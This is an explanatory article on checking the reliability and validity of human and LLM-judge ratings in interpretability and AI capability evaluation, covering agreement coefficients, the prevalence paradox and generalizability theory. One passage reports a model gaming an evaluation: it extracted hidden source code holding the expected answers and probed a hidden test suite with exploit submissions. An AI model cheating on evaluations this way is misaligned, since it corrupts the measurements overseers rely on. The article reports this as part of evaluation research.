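# Validating human and automated judgements in AI interpretability and capability evaluation

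## What is judged in interpretability and capability evaluation

Interpretability research studies which internal parts of an AI model respond to which inputs, and what those parts contribute to the output. Capability evaluation gives a model tasks and scores what it does. Most of the numbers published in both fields start as judgements about single cases. For example, a researcher looks at a few dozen snippets of text and concludes that one component of a model responds to legal language, or a grader reads the record of an AI agent's work and decides that the agent finished the job.

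The rater is the person or machine that gives the judgement, and the item is the single thing judged. Many raters are now machines. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to give verdicts in place of a person. Researchers use LLM judges mostly because expert grading is slow and expensive, as RAND observes in a report on automated grading. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

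### From a feature to "legal language"

Single neurons are hard to study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They addressed this problem with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to express a model's internal activations as a combination of a few active units, called features, drawn from a large pool. In the run they studied most closely, they obtained 4,096 features from a 512-neuron layer of a very small language model. Training does not label the features, so someone has to look at the text on which each feature is active and find a description that fits.

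If a feature is described as "legal language", the item being judged is the feature together with that description. The first judgement is the choice of text, made before anyone reads an example. A feature for maritime insurance clauses can only be evaluated on a sample that contains such clauses. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which automated the whole procedure, collected activations over a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). In an SAE with about 131,000 features, on average 30% of the features in a layer were active no more than 200 times on that sample, and 15% were never active.

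Researchers must also choose which passages to show the rater. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 the 40 passages on which each feature was most active. Bricken and colleagues distrusted that practice because many neurons seem to have one meaning in their strongest examples but not in weaker ones. They divided the range between zero and maximum activation into 11 intervals and sampled from all of them.

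The wording of a feature's label must also be judged. "Legal language", "contracts" and "words of obligation" may all fit the same 40 passages, yet lead to different predictions about whether the feature is active on a divorce judgment. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists one from a small open model under the machine-written label "indications of legal obligations or contract language". The output words that this feature promotes most include "marriages", "wed", "married" and "divorced". The label could be wrong, half right (a marriage is a contract too), or right about the feature's inputs only; the word list is a rough guide for a feature so early in a network. A feature of another model has a similar label on Neuronpedia, "phrases related to legal matters, contracts, agreements, and requests", but is active on 0.552% of tokens, against 9.865% for the marriage feature. The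 models and texts differ, but a reader who saw only the two labels would think the features were almost the same.

The 2025 study on language-specific concepts gave an LLM judge a feature's description and 100 new examples, and had it sort them into the 50 on which the feature was active and the 50 on which it was not. Describing and scoring 540 features this way cost about $50. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), the judge instead rates the description, giving 0 or 1 for whether it covers each example and 1 to 5 for whether it gives one clear, specific account. Human judging takes far more labour. In the study by Bricken and colleagues, one co-author, working blind, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons against a rubric.

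When the researchers pooled these verdicts, the median feature interval scored 12 on that rubric and the median neuron scored 0. They treated anything above 8 as quite interpretable, though they call this cut-off very subjective. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, the company's summary of the work, describes more than 4,000 features that "separately represent things like DNA sequences, legal language, HTTP requests" and more. This goes beyond the human scores, because a person had scored only a small sample of the features (Claude, Anthropic's own model, scored features on a larger scale) and because "represent" claims more than "is active on". Bricken and colleagues did test the stronger claim, with experiments on what features do to the model's output, but their detailed case studies covered contexts that a simple program can recognise, such as Arabic script and DNA sequences, and no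 such program exists for legal language.

### From a transcript to a completed task

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps, and its transcript is the record of those steps. In capability evaluation too, people make many decisions before anyone judges a result. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators first settle why they are running an evaluation and then define the "measurement construct", the specific ability they want to measure. They then need tasks that require that ability. In January METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, enlarged its suite of software tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to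 game or the scoring function had errors. For 26 of the revised tasks, METR also changed its estimate of how long a person would need. It uses those estimates to calculate its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

The rubric defines what counts as "completed". A grader may check only the end state (the file exists, the tests pass) or every step the agent took. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate a computer, has an LLM judge decide which subgoal each step serves and whether the step completes it. *EVIDENT* (2026) classifies apparent successes as true, ungrounded or hallucinated, according to whether the agent's claims rest on evidence. In *EVIDENT*, human annotators and LLM judges rarely disagreed about whether the task had succeeded, but they disagreed more often about the evidence.

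The rule for combining a judge's verdicts can matter as much as the verdicts. In *OSWorld-Pro*, a subgoal counts as completed if the judge marks at least one step as completing it. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of steps this way, and its errors are independent. Over 50 steps aimed at the same unfinished subgoal, the subgoal will be counted as completed about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) ran its judge several times, took the majority vote and compared the result with human ratings. It counted ambiguous cases as agreeing with the judge, which can only raise the reported agreement.

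A published figure can depend heavily on a single scoring rule, as METR (2026) showed when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's standard rule scores such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). For the same set of runs, excluding those with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and scoring them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR regarded none of these figures as robust. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion was also a judgement, and could not have been calculated from the verdicts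 on individual runs.

### Truth, labels and error rates

Assessing such judgements requires distinguishing ground truth from reference labels. Ground truth is the actual state of affairs that a judgement is about, whether or not anyone knows it. A reference label is the label researchers treat as correct when they score a rater, and it may be wrong. When a paper reports that its LLM judge is "90% accurate", this nearly always means that the judge matched 90% of the reference labels.

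Reliability is how far judgements stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the day, the order of the items or the rater. It includes repeatability, which is a single rater's consistency over repeated ratings, and reproducibility, which is consistency between raters on the same items. Validity is how far a judgement or score measures what people say it measures. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, an essay by data scientists, explains the difference with a bathroom scale. A scale that shows the same wrong weight every morning is reliable but less valid than the doctor's. If someone used it to measure height, the readings would still be consistent but would not be valid, even though height and weight are correlated. Validity does require reliability, because a measure that changes at random cannot be a valid measure of anything.

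Error rates should be reported with the counts behind them. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, used GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge for 90 of its 100 tasks. It also had human annotators grade 290 of the same decisions without seeing the judge's verdicts, and they reached a consensus on 278.

| | Annotators: pass | Annotators: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge: pass | 186 | 12 | 198 |
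| LLM judge: fail | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 202 | 76 | 278 |

Here "pass" is the positive verdict and the annotators' consensus is the reference label. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the rater calls positive (186 of 202, or 92%). Specificity is the share of truly negative items that it calls negative (64 of 76, or 84%). Prevalence is the share of all items that are truly positive (202 of 278, or 73%). These three figures use the column totals. Readers of results usually need the positive predictive value, which uses the row total and is the share of the judge's passes that are correct (186 of 198, or 94%). All four figures apply to this sample. *ShellBench* chose the decisions partly by the judge's verdicts, so the table's mix of passes and fails differs from the full benchmark's, and sensitivity and specificity would need reweighting before anyone applied them there.

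The predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. Imagine a judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity that screens 10,000 transcripts for cheating, and suppose that 5% of them contain it. Of the 500 cheating runs the judge flags 475. Of the 9,500 honest runs it wrongly flags 5%, which is also 475. Half of its 950 accusations are false. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

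The same judge would be correct in 95% of its positive verdicts at a prevalence of 50%. A test built from 50 active and 50 inactive examples therefore makes a feature description look more accurate than it would be on ordinary text. If a rater with those error rates checked each token of ordinary text for a feature active on 0.552% of tokens, fewer than one in ten of its positive verdicts would be correct.

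The *ShellBench* counts contain a small natural example. On safety criteria, the annotators confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails, compared with 80% of its fails over the whole sample. The judge wrongly failed about 8% of the items that deserved a pass in both cases, but true failures were rarer on safety criteria, at 13% of items against 27%. With only 17 fails the figures are rough, but the difference is in the direction the formula predicts.

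Rarity can also make a modest-looking result impressive. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens of the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, and 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature is active. For that to happen the feature has to stay silent on more than 99.9% of everything else. (The share falls to 25% where the feature is barely active and rises to 98% where it is strongly active, so the description "Arabic script" is much safer at one end of the range.)

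Authors use these words differently, so it helps to check each paper's definitions. Bricken and colleagues call a feature specific if the context is usually present when the feature is on, which is positive predictive value. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) accepts a judge of lying only if its "false-positive rate" is at most 15%, and defines that rate as the share of the judge's "lie" labels that humans reject. The cheating detector above has a false-positive rate of 50% by that definition and 5% by the usual one, which is one minus specificity.

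### Three kinds of truth

What counts as validating a rater depends on what sort of truth the item has.

Some judgements have a correct answer that can be established with enough money. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and an engineer can run a program on new inputs. Evaluators can then validate a rater by obtaining the correct answer for some of the items and counting the rater's errors. NAAIMES recommends this for automated scoring in general, using human judgements on a representative sample. However, the check itself can fail. When GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite, passing the tests was no longer good evidence that the program worked, and only someone who read the transcript could notice that the reference label no longer matched the ground truth.

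What a feature represents is harder to judge. There is presumably a correct answer, but no one can observe it directly, however much they spend. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a textbook chapter, says that explanations have no ground truth in real-world data and that researchers can generate something like it only by simulation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) describe the same problem for SAEs in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*.

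Accurate labels can still leave it unclear what a feature tracks. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for SAE features that track 26 fact patterns from trade-secret law, for example that the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement. Language models wrote and labelled the passages, and a human audit agreed with the labels on 217 of 220. Classifiers built on a single well-chosen feature ranked passages with the pattern above passages without it about 95% of the time. But a classifier that used only words and word pairs from the text, not the model's internals, also did almost perfectly. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the features follow the legal idea or the vocabulary lawyers use for it, and more accurate labels on the same passages would not settle the question. Researchers have to test such descriptions indirectly. They can use cases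 where rival descriptions predict different results, such as contract terms in plain words or legal words in a cookery column. They can also intervene on a feature. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero and found that the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. Or researchers can deliberately build a property into a model and check whether raters find it.

Other judgements are partly about standards. Whether a report is good, or an answer complete enough, depends on what the person asking requires. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. The judge rejected answers that the humans accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted answers that they rejected in 0.9%. Some of the rejected answers were factually consistent but underspecified. The facts of the law cannot settle whether the judge was inaccurate or strict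 in rejecting these, because that depends on how complete an answer must be. *ClawTrack* (2026) found somewhat lower agreement between judge and experts on whether an agent had checked its results sufficiently than on its other criteria, and attributed this to the subjectivity of "sufficient".

Validation in such cases starts with the definition. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored the outputs of a group of cooperating agents after an earlier judge had flagged agents for false statements they were only reporting from a teammate. New judges largely reproduced the old verdicts when they counted every mention of a falsehood, but disagreed with them when they counted only what the agent itself asserted. Once the people who will use the result have chosen between such definitions, an evaluator can measure how faithfully a rater applies the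 chosen one, though the choice itself has no error rate to measure. If experts and lay readers still disagree about which reports are good, an evaluator can publish both sets of scores, or say whose standard the single score follows.

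## Agreement between raters and what it leaves unknown

When nobody can look up the right answer, the usual first step is to give the same items to two or more raters and count how often they agree. Percent agreement is the number of items on which two raters give the same verdict, divided by the number of items. It is easy to over-interpret, because raters can agree often without looking at the items. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* illustrates this with two people who decide whether photographs contain a guitar. If each rolls a die and answers "guitar" only on a six, they agree on 72% of the photographs. If each rolls two dice and answers "guitar" only on a double six, they agree on about 95%. (The essay prints 85%, but (35/36)² + (1/36)² is 0.946.)

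### Correcting for chance

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to remove this chance agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The expected agreement pₑ is the agreement the two raters would reach if each answered at random but kept their own rate of "yes" answers. For yes/no verdicts, it is the product of the two raters' "yes" shares plus the product of their "no" shares. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for raters who answer at random. It applies when two raters, working independently, each put every item into one of a fixed set of categories.

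Many projects have more than two raters, gaps in the ratings, or scores on a scale. Krippendorff's alpha allows for all of these:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. For categories, it is 0 if the ratings match and 1 if they differ. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts for much less than a 1 against a 5. Cohen's kappa has the same form, 1 − (1 − pₒ)/(1 − pₑ), but it calculates expected agreement from each rater's own rates, while Krippendorff's alpha pools them. The two coefficients are nearly the same when there are two raters who answer "yes" about equally often.

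### The prevalence paradox

Suppose that two raters judge two sets of 100 items each.

| | Both yes | Only first yes | Only second yes | Both no | Agreement | κ | α | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Set B | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.81 |

In set A the raters say "yes" to 49 and 46 items. Expected agreement is 0.49 × 0.46 + 0.51 × 0.54 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. In set B they say "yes" to 90 and 85 items. Expected agreement rises to 0.78, and kappa falls to 0.07/0.22 = 0.32. The raters disagree on 15 items in each set, but kappa is less than half as large in set B.

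Kappa can fall in this way even when the raters are no less accurate. Suppose two raters each classify 90% of the true positives and 90% of the true negatives correctly, and make independent errors. They agree on 82% of items at any prevalence, but their kappa is 0.64 when prevalence is 50% and 0.25 when it is 5%. The *ShellBench* counts in the previous section contain a milder case. The LLM judge matched the annotators on 90% of all decisions and 90% of the safety decisions, where true failures were rarer, but kappa is 0.75 over the whole sample and 0.61 on the safety criteria.

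This is a defect if kappa is supposed to measure the raters' skill, since kappa also depends on the mix of items. If it is supposed to measure how well the verdicts separate the items in a given set, a low value in set B is reasonable, because there is little to separate. In either case, kappas from benchmarks with different prevalence are not comparable.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another coefficient, AC1, as a remedy. It has the same form as kappa, but for yes/no verdicts its expected agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. Gwet assumes that raters know the answer for most items and guess at random on the rest. He estimates the share of guessed items from how evenly the answers are split, as 4π(1 − π), and expects raters to agree by chance on half of them. In set B, π is 0.875, expected agreement is 0.22 and AC1 is 0.81.

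The objection to AC1 is that its estimate of chance agreement can be too low when answers are lopsided. Such answers may mean that the raters are sure of themselves, but they may also mean only that positives are rare or that the raters habitually say "no". Suppose two raters never look at the items and each says "no" at random 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items. AC1 puts expected agreement at only 9.5%, so their AC1 would be 0.90, while their kappa would be 0. This weakness matters for rare properties, such as a feature that is active on one token in two hundred.

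No single coefficient can replace the four counts, which also let an evaluator compute agreement separately for each verdict. In set B the raters gave 175 "yes" verdicts between them, of which the other rater matched 160 (91%), and 25 "no" verdicts, of which the other rater matched only 10 (40%). An evaluator who needs dependable "no" verdicts learns more from that 40% than from any of the coefficients.

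### Scores on a scale

For numerical scores the standard coefficient is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items. When every rater scores every item, and the raters stand for a larger population of possible raters, its usual form is ICC(2,1):

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Rater variance measures differences in severity, since some raters score every item lower than others do. If only the ranking of the items matters, the analyst can leave rater variance out of the denominator, which gives the "consistency" version of the ICC. The two versions can differ widely. With an item variance of 100, a residual variance of 25 and a rater variance of 125, the consistency version is 0.80 and ICC(2,1) is 0.40.

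LLM judges differ greatly in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. All 12 correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but the average scores of the harshest and the most lenient judge were 219 points apart. In a second collection of essays, in English, the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Subtracting 100 points from every essay leaves a rater's correlation unchanged but could put a student below the pass mark. Changing the version of a model also changed its severity in all five comparisons, by up to 133 points.

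Averaging repeated runs of one judge does not remove its severity, because a model's habits recur across runs. In Sunkavalli's data, two runs were enough to make a judge's average highly repeatable, but on three of the four sets of English essays the judges remained less accurate than a second trained human. Calibrating the judges against human-scored essays did remove the offset. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran judges 50 times per question, estimated ICC(2,1), and found diminishing returns in stability beyond about 20 runs.

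### Splitting the variance

The ICC above divides variance into three parts. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides it into as many parts as the study design allows. A generalizability study estimates how much variance comes from each source, and a decision study uses those estimates to predict how reliable scores would be with more raters or tasks. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), Song, Lee and Jiao applied the theory to scores that two human raters and seven LLMs gave to 120 essays by 30 learners of Chinese. The human raters were more reliable overall, and combining them with the LLMs improved reliability.

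In that study the thing to be measured was the student. On a benchmark it is the AI system, and Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied the theory to benchmarks on which an LLM judge scores open-ended answers. The model treats each score as a sum of an overall mean, an effect of the system, an effect of the item, an effect of the judge, all the interactions between these, and noise from run to run. If two systems answer the same items and face the same judges, a hard question lowers both scores and a harsh judge does too, so those effects cancel when one system's score is subtracted from the other's. The terms that involve the system remain:

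error variance = V(system × item)/nᵢ + V(system × judge)/nⱼ + V(system × item × judge)/(nᵢnⱼ) + V(noise)/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

Here nᵢ is the number of items, nⱼ the number of judges and nᵣ the number of runs. Reliability is the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance.

The system × judge term is a judge's liking for a particular system. Suppose one judge favours a system's habit of answering in bullet points and gives it an extra 0.2 points on average. Going from 30 items to 30,000 averages out nearly all the other noise but leaves the 0.2 points, because the judge brings the same taste to every item. The formula divides this term by the number of judges, not the number of items. With one judge, adding items therefore brings reliability closer to V(system) / (V(system) + V(system × judge)) but never above it.

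Anand estimated the terms from about 350,000 judgements. The systems were 14 models, each under three prompt configurations. Nine judges scored every answer three times from 0 to 5. The items came from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a new set, for which Anand kept only questions that separated systems well. The next table gives the smallest detectable difference on MT-Bench, which is the gap that two equally good systems would exceed by chance in only 5% of comparisons. The first two rows are Anand's figures, and the rest follow from the formula and the published variance components.

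| Judges | Items | Smallest detectable difference (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.48 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.47 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.37 |

Adding a second judge on 30 items helps about as much as giving the first judge many hundreds more items. More judges do not remove the need for items, because V(system × item) is divided only by the number of items. With a budget of 360 gradings on MT-Bench, Anand's best allocation is 60 items, each graded by six judges.

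The ceiling depends on which judges are included. Three of the nine were included to test the method, among them a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With all nine, the single-judge ceiling on MT-Bench was 0.60, and no item set reached the conventional threshold of 0.8. With only the six current models, the ceiling was 0.798 on MT-Bench, just short of the threshold, and between 0.83 and 0.93 on the other three sets. Anand also replaced a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, which reduced the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 at 30 items from 18 to 3.

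Asking judges which of two answers is better raised the ceiling to 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000), nearly removing it, though this result comes from only 11 systems and four judges. However, the judges favoured the first answer. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons. Evaluators can balance the order of the answers, but only 16% of the papers that Anand audited had controlled for order.

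Anand also collected 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale. All were smaller than the 0.54 in the table. But the 0.54 comes from the nine-judge panel and the generic rubric, and the system × judge term is an error only when generalising to other judges. Researchers who claim only that one named model prefers the new system do not have to count it. Most readers want the wider claim, though, and for them the objection holds.

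A generalizability study can separate only the sources of variance that the researchers varied. Anand held the wording of the instructions fixed within each protocol. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used 48 wordings, both orders of the answers and repeated calls. The researchers then lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0. For the judge Qwen3.6-27B, the estimated probability that two identical calls disagree fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but the variation due to wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. A researcher who only repeated the same call would have concluded that the judge had become almost perfectly reliable, even though its verdict now depended more on the wording of the instructions.

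### Classical test theory and item response theory

Other researchers have borrowed from the theory of exams. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus error, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. For a test with K yes/no questions, a common estimate is the Kuder-Richardson coefficient:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

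Here pⱼ is the share of test-takers who get question j right, and s² is the variance of their total scores. The coefficient is high when test-takers who do well on one question tend to do well on the others. If an LLM judge checks answers against a list of K points, an evaluator can compute KR-20 from the verdicts without reference labels, and might mistake the result for a measure of the judge's reliability.

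Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that this reading is wrong. Zhu constructed 210 short science answers, each containing a known subset of ten points, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check them. On the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the true ones, so a judge that never erred would have had almost the same mediocre reliability. Haiku erred on 4.72% of verdicts, nearly always by accepting a point that was absent. In simulations with that error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. This is another form of the prevalence paradox, since a reliability ratio falls when the items are alike, regardless of who judges them.

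The two coefficients were nearly equal partly by coincidence. If the judge's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47, but the errors clustered within answers, which pushed it back up. Errors can therefore raise the coefficient. Zhu recommends also computing any such coefficient on trusted labels and reporting the judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection, which require labels. The study used one judge and 13 questions, but the argument about the formula does not depend on them.

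Item response theory models each response instead of the total. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, assumed that each answer j has a hidden quality θⱼ, and that under prompt wording p the judge gives it a score of at least k with probability

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ)))

The parameter αₚ describes how sharply the score responds to quality under that wording, and βₚₖ is the quality at which a score of k or more has a 50% probability. The researchers fitted this model to seven judges under four versions of each prompt (the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms). They measured how much each judge's use of the scale changed between versions, and treated values below 0.1 as acceptable. They also computed marginal reliability, which is the share of variance in the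 estimated θ that is not estimation error, and treated values above 0.7 as acceptable.

One figure can be good when the other is poor. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether news summaries were faithful to their articles, the first figure was good, at 0.07, but marginal reliability was only 0.55. Choi and colleagues say that a low value suggests a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that this value too depends on how much the samples vary. If nearly all the summaries were about equally faithful, even a perfect judge would score low. The objection seems right, so the 0.55 doesn't show whether Gemini or the collection of summaries was at fault.

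The results on generated images are harder to excuse, because marginal reliability was high for every judge, from 0.80 to 0.96, yet the correlation between the judges' scores and human ratings was close to zero. Calling θ "quality" is an assumption. The model infers θ from the judge's own scores, so θ is whatever the judge responds to consistently, and on these images that was apparently not what the human raters had in mind.

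Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested for this kind of failure directly. They asked judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then made small edits to the claims. Some edits, such as reordering clauses, should not change the verdict, while others, such as turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins, should. Human annotators confirmed which edits should change it. At settings where they kept their verdict after at least 90% of the irrelevant edits, seven judges kept it after 94.5% of those edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. They were worse at noticing when a claim had become more confident than when it had become broader. Chen and colleagues do not combine the two rates into one number, because a program that always answers "acceptable" would keep its verdict after every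 irrelevant edit but miss every relevant one.

### Rating experts without an answer key

Discrimination can also be built into a measure of expertise that needs no reference labels. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed one, based on an idea of the statistician William Cochran. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index (CWS) rests on the thought that an expert should give different scores to different items, and the same score to the same item when it comes round again:

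CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

For n items that a rater scores r times each, discrimination is r × Σ(item mean − overall mean)² / (n − 1), and inconsistency is Σ(score − item mean)² / (n(r − 1)). The index is the ratio of discrimination to inconsistency, and it is about 1 for a rater who scores at random. A rater who gives every item the same score has zero discrimination, so doing this does not produce a high index.

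However, it can reward a rater who is wrong. In this invented example, two raters read four reports twice. Rater A believes longer reports are better, but the longest in this batch happen to be the worst.

| Report | Correct score | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 9 | 2, 2 | 9, 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 4, 5 | 8, 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7, 7 | 3, 5 |
| 4 (longest) | 2 | 9, 8 | 1, 4 |

Rater A puts the reports in exactly the reverse of the correct order, but has a discrimination of 16.3 and an inconsistency of only 0.25, which gives a CWS of 65. Rater B is erratic but puts the reports in the right order, with a discrimination of 12.2, an inconsistency of 3.25 and a CWS of 3.7. The index therefore ranks A far above B. A high CWS is at best necessary for expertise, not sufficient, though the index does help identify raters who cannot reproduce their own distinctions.

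The denominator of CWS, inconsistency, needs particular attention with LLM judges. A judge that returns identical scores on every repeat has zero inconsistency, so its CWS is infinite if it makes any distinctions at all. Repeated calls may also fail to produce new judgements. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated calls initially returned stored copies of earlier responses, because the service relaying them saved responses for reuse.

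### From agreement to correctness

People nevertheless treat agreement as evidence that raters are right, and often they have good reason to. The argument has four premises:

1. Two raters agree more often than chance would explain.
2. They did not confer, so something about the items must account for the extra agreement.
3. The only thing about the items that affects both raters' answers is the truth.
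4. Each rater's answers tend towards the truth and not away from it.

If all four hold, a verdict the raters agree on is more likely to be correct than either rater's verdict alone. Suppose half the items are positive, each rater is right on 80% of positives and 80% of negatives, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 64% of the items and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Of the verdicts they share, 94% are correct.

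Kappa and related statistics provide evidence about the first premise, and blind rating meets the part of the second that rules out conferring. Agreement can't be used to check the fourth premise, because two raters who were each right only 20% of the time would also agree on 68% of the items. There are often other reasons to find that premise plausible.

When raters share a bias, the third premise fails. That premise amounts to conditional independence, which means that once the truth about an item is fixed, one rater's error gives no information about the other's. Suppose both raters accept the longer answers, and length gives the right verdict on 80% of items, so each rater is as accurate as before. They now agree on every item, so kappa rises from 0.36 to 1, but only 80% of their shared verdicts are correct, compared with 94% before. If length were unrelated to the truth, kappa would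 still be 1, but the verdicts would be no better than chance.

Without the third premise, the agreement rate only sets bounds on the raters' error rate. On a yes/no item with a definite answer, two raters make exactly one error together if they disagree, and either none or two if they agree. In sets A and B above, the raters disagree on 15 of 100 items, so they make between 15 and 185 errors in 200 verdicts, and their average accuracy is between 7.5% and 92.5%. Frequent agreement is therefore compatible with both low and high error rates, although frequent disagreement does prove that at least one rater is often wrong.

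Raters in AI evaluation may also rely on shared cues of this kind. Chen and colleagues found that simple models that read only surface features could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets used to validate judges, including 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. A judge could therefore match many of those votes without assessing what the answers say. The finding does not show that the human voters relied on surface features, since better answers may also be longer.

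Raters can also become more reliable without agreeing much more with experts. Using a set of news summaries, Anand increased the number of judges from one to nine and the number of items from 10 to 50, and reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation with the consensus of three experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and it did not improve over the last four steps.

A better test compares raters who are likely to make different mistakes. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* gives the example of the speed of light, which physicists can measure from the motion of Jupiter's moon Io or with lasers. The two methods share few sources of error. For human raters, the essay describes cross-replication reliability, a version of kappa that compares every rating from one group, such as laypeople, with every rating of the same item from another, such as experts. Since experts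 also disagree among themselves, the analyst can divide the result by √(IRR₁ × IRR₂), where IRR₁ and IRR₂ are the agreement coefficients within each group. This estimates how closely the groups' averaged ratings would correspond without random disagreement.

Comparing groups of raters reveals only the biases that the groups do not share. If experts and laypeople both favour longer answers, that shared preference will raise their agreement. The same caution applies to panels of LLM judges, which tend to agree more within a model family than across families.

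## Whether interpretability judgements repeat

An explanation score for a feature depends on the collection of text, the passages shown, the model that writes the description and the model that judges it. Researchers usually make each of these choices only once. If another sensible choice would have given a different score, the score reflects the procedure as well as the feature.

### How a feature gets a score

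The usual automated procedure has three steps.

1. Researchers run a collection of text, called a corpus, through the model and record where the feature is active.
2. They show some of the most strongly activating passages to a language model, the explainer, which writes a description of one or two sentences.
3. They give the description to a second language model, the judge, which has to predict the feature's activity on test passages without seeing the real activations. The score measures how good the predictions are.

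*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examines four ways of carrying out the third step. In simulation scoring, the judge predicts how strongly the feature is active, on a scale of 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In the original method, the judge makes a prediction for every token, but with the prompt printed in the paper, it gives one number per passage.

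In detection scoring, the judge says only whether the feature is active somewhere in a passage. The standard test uses ten passages where the feature is active and ten random ones where it is not. The score is the AUC, which for yes/no verdicts is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and 0.5 is chance. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. This score is also an AUC.

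In purity scoring, the judge first rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the described concept. The researchers then discard the passages rated 1 and rank the rest by the feature's activation. The score is the ranking's average precision, which is high if the passages that express the concept come at the top.

### Changing one choice at a time

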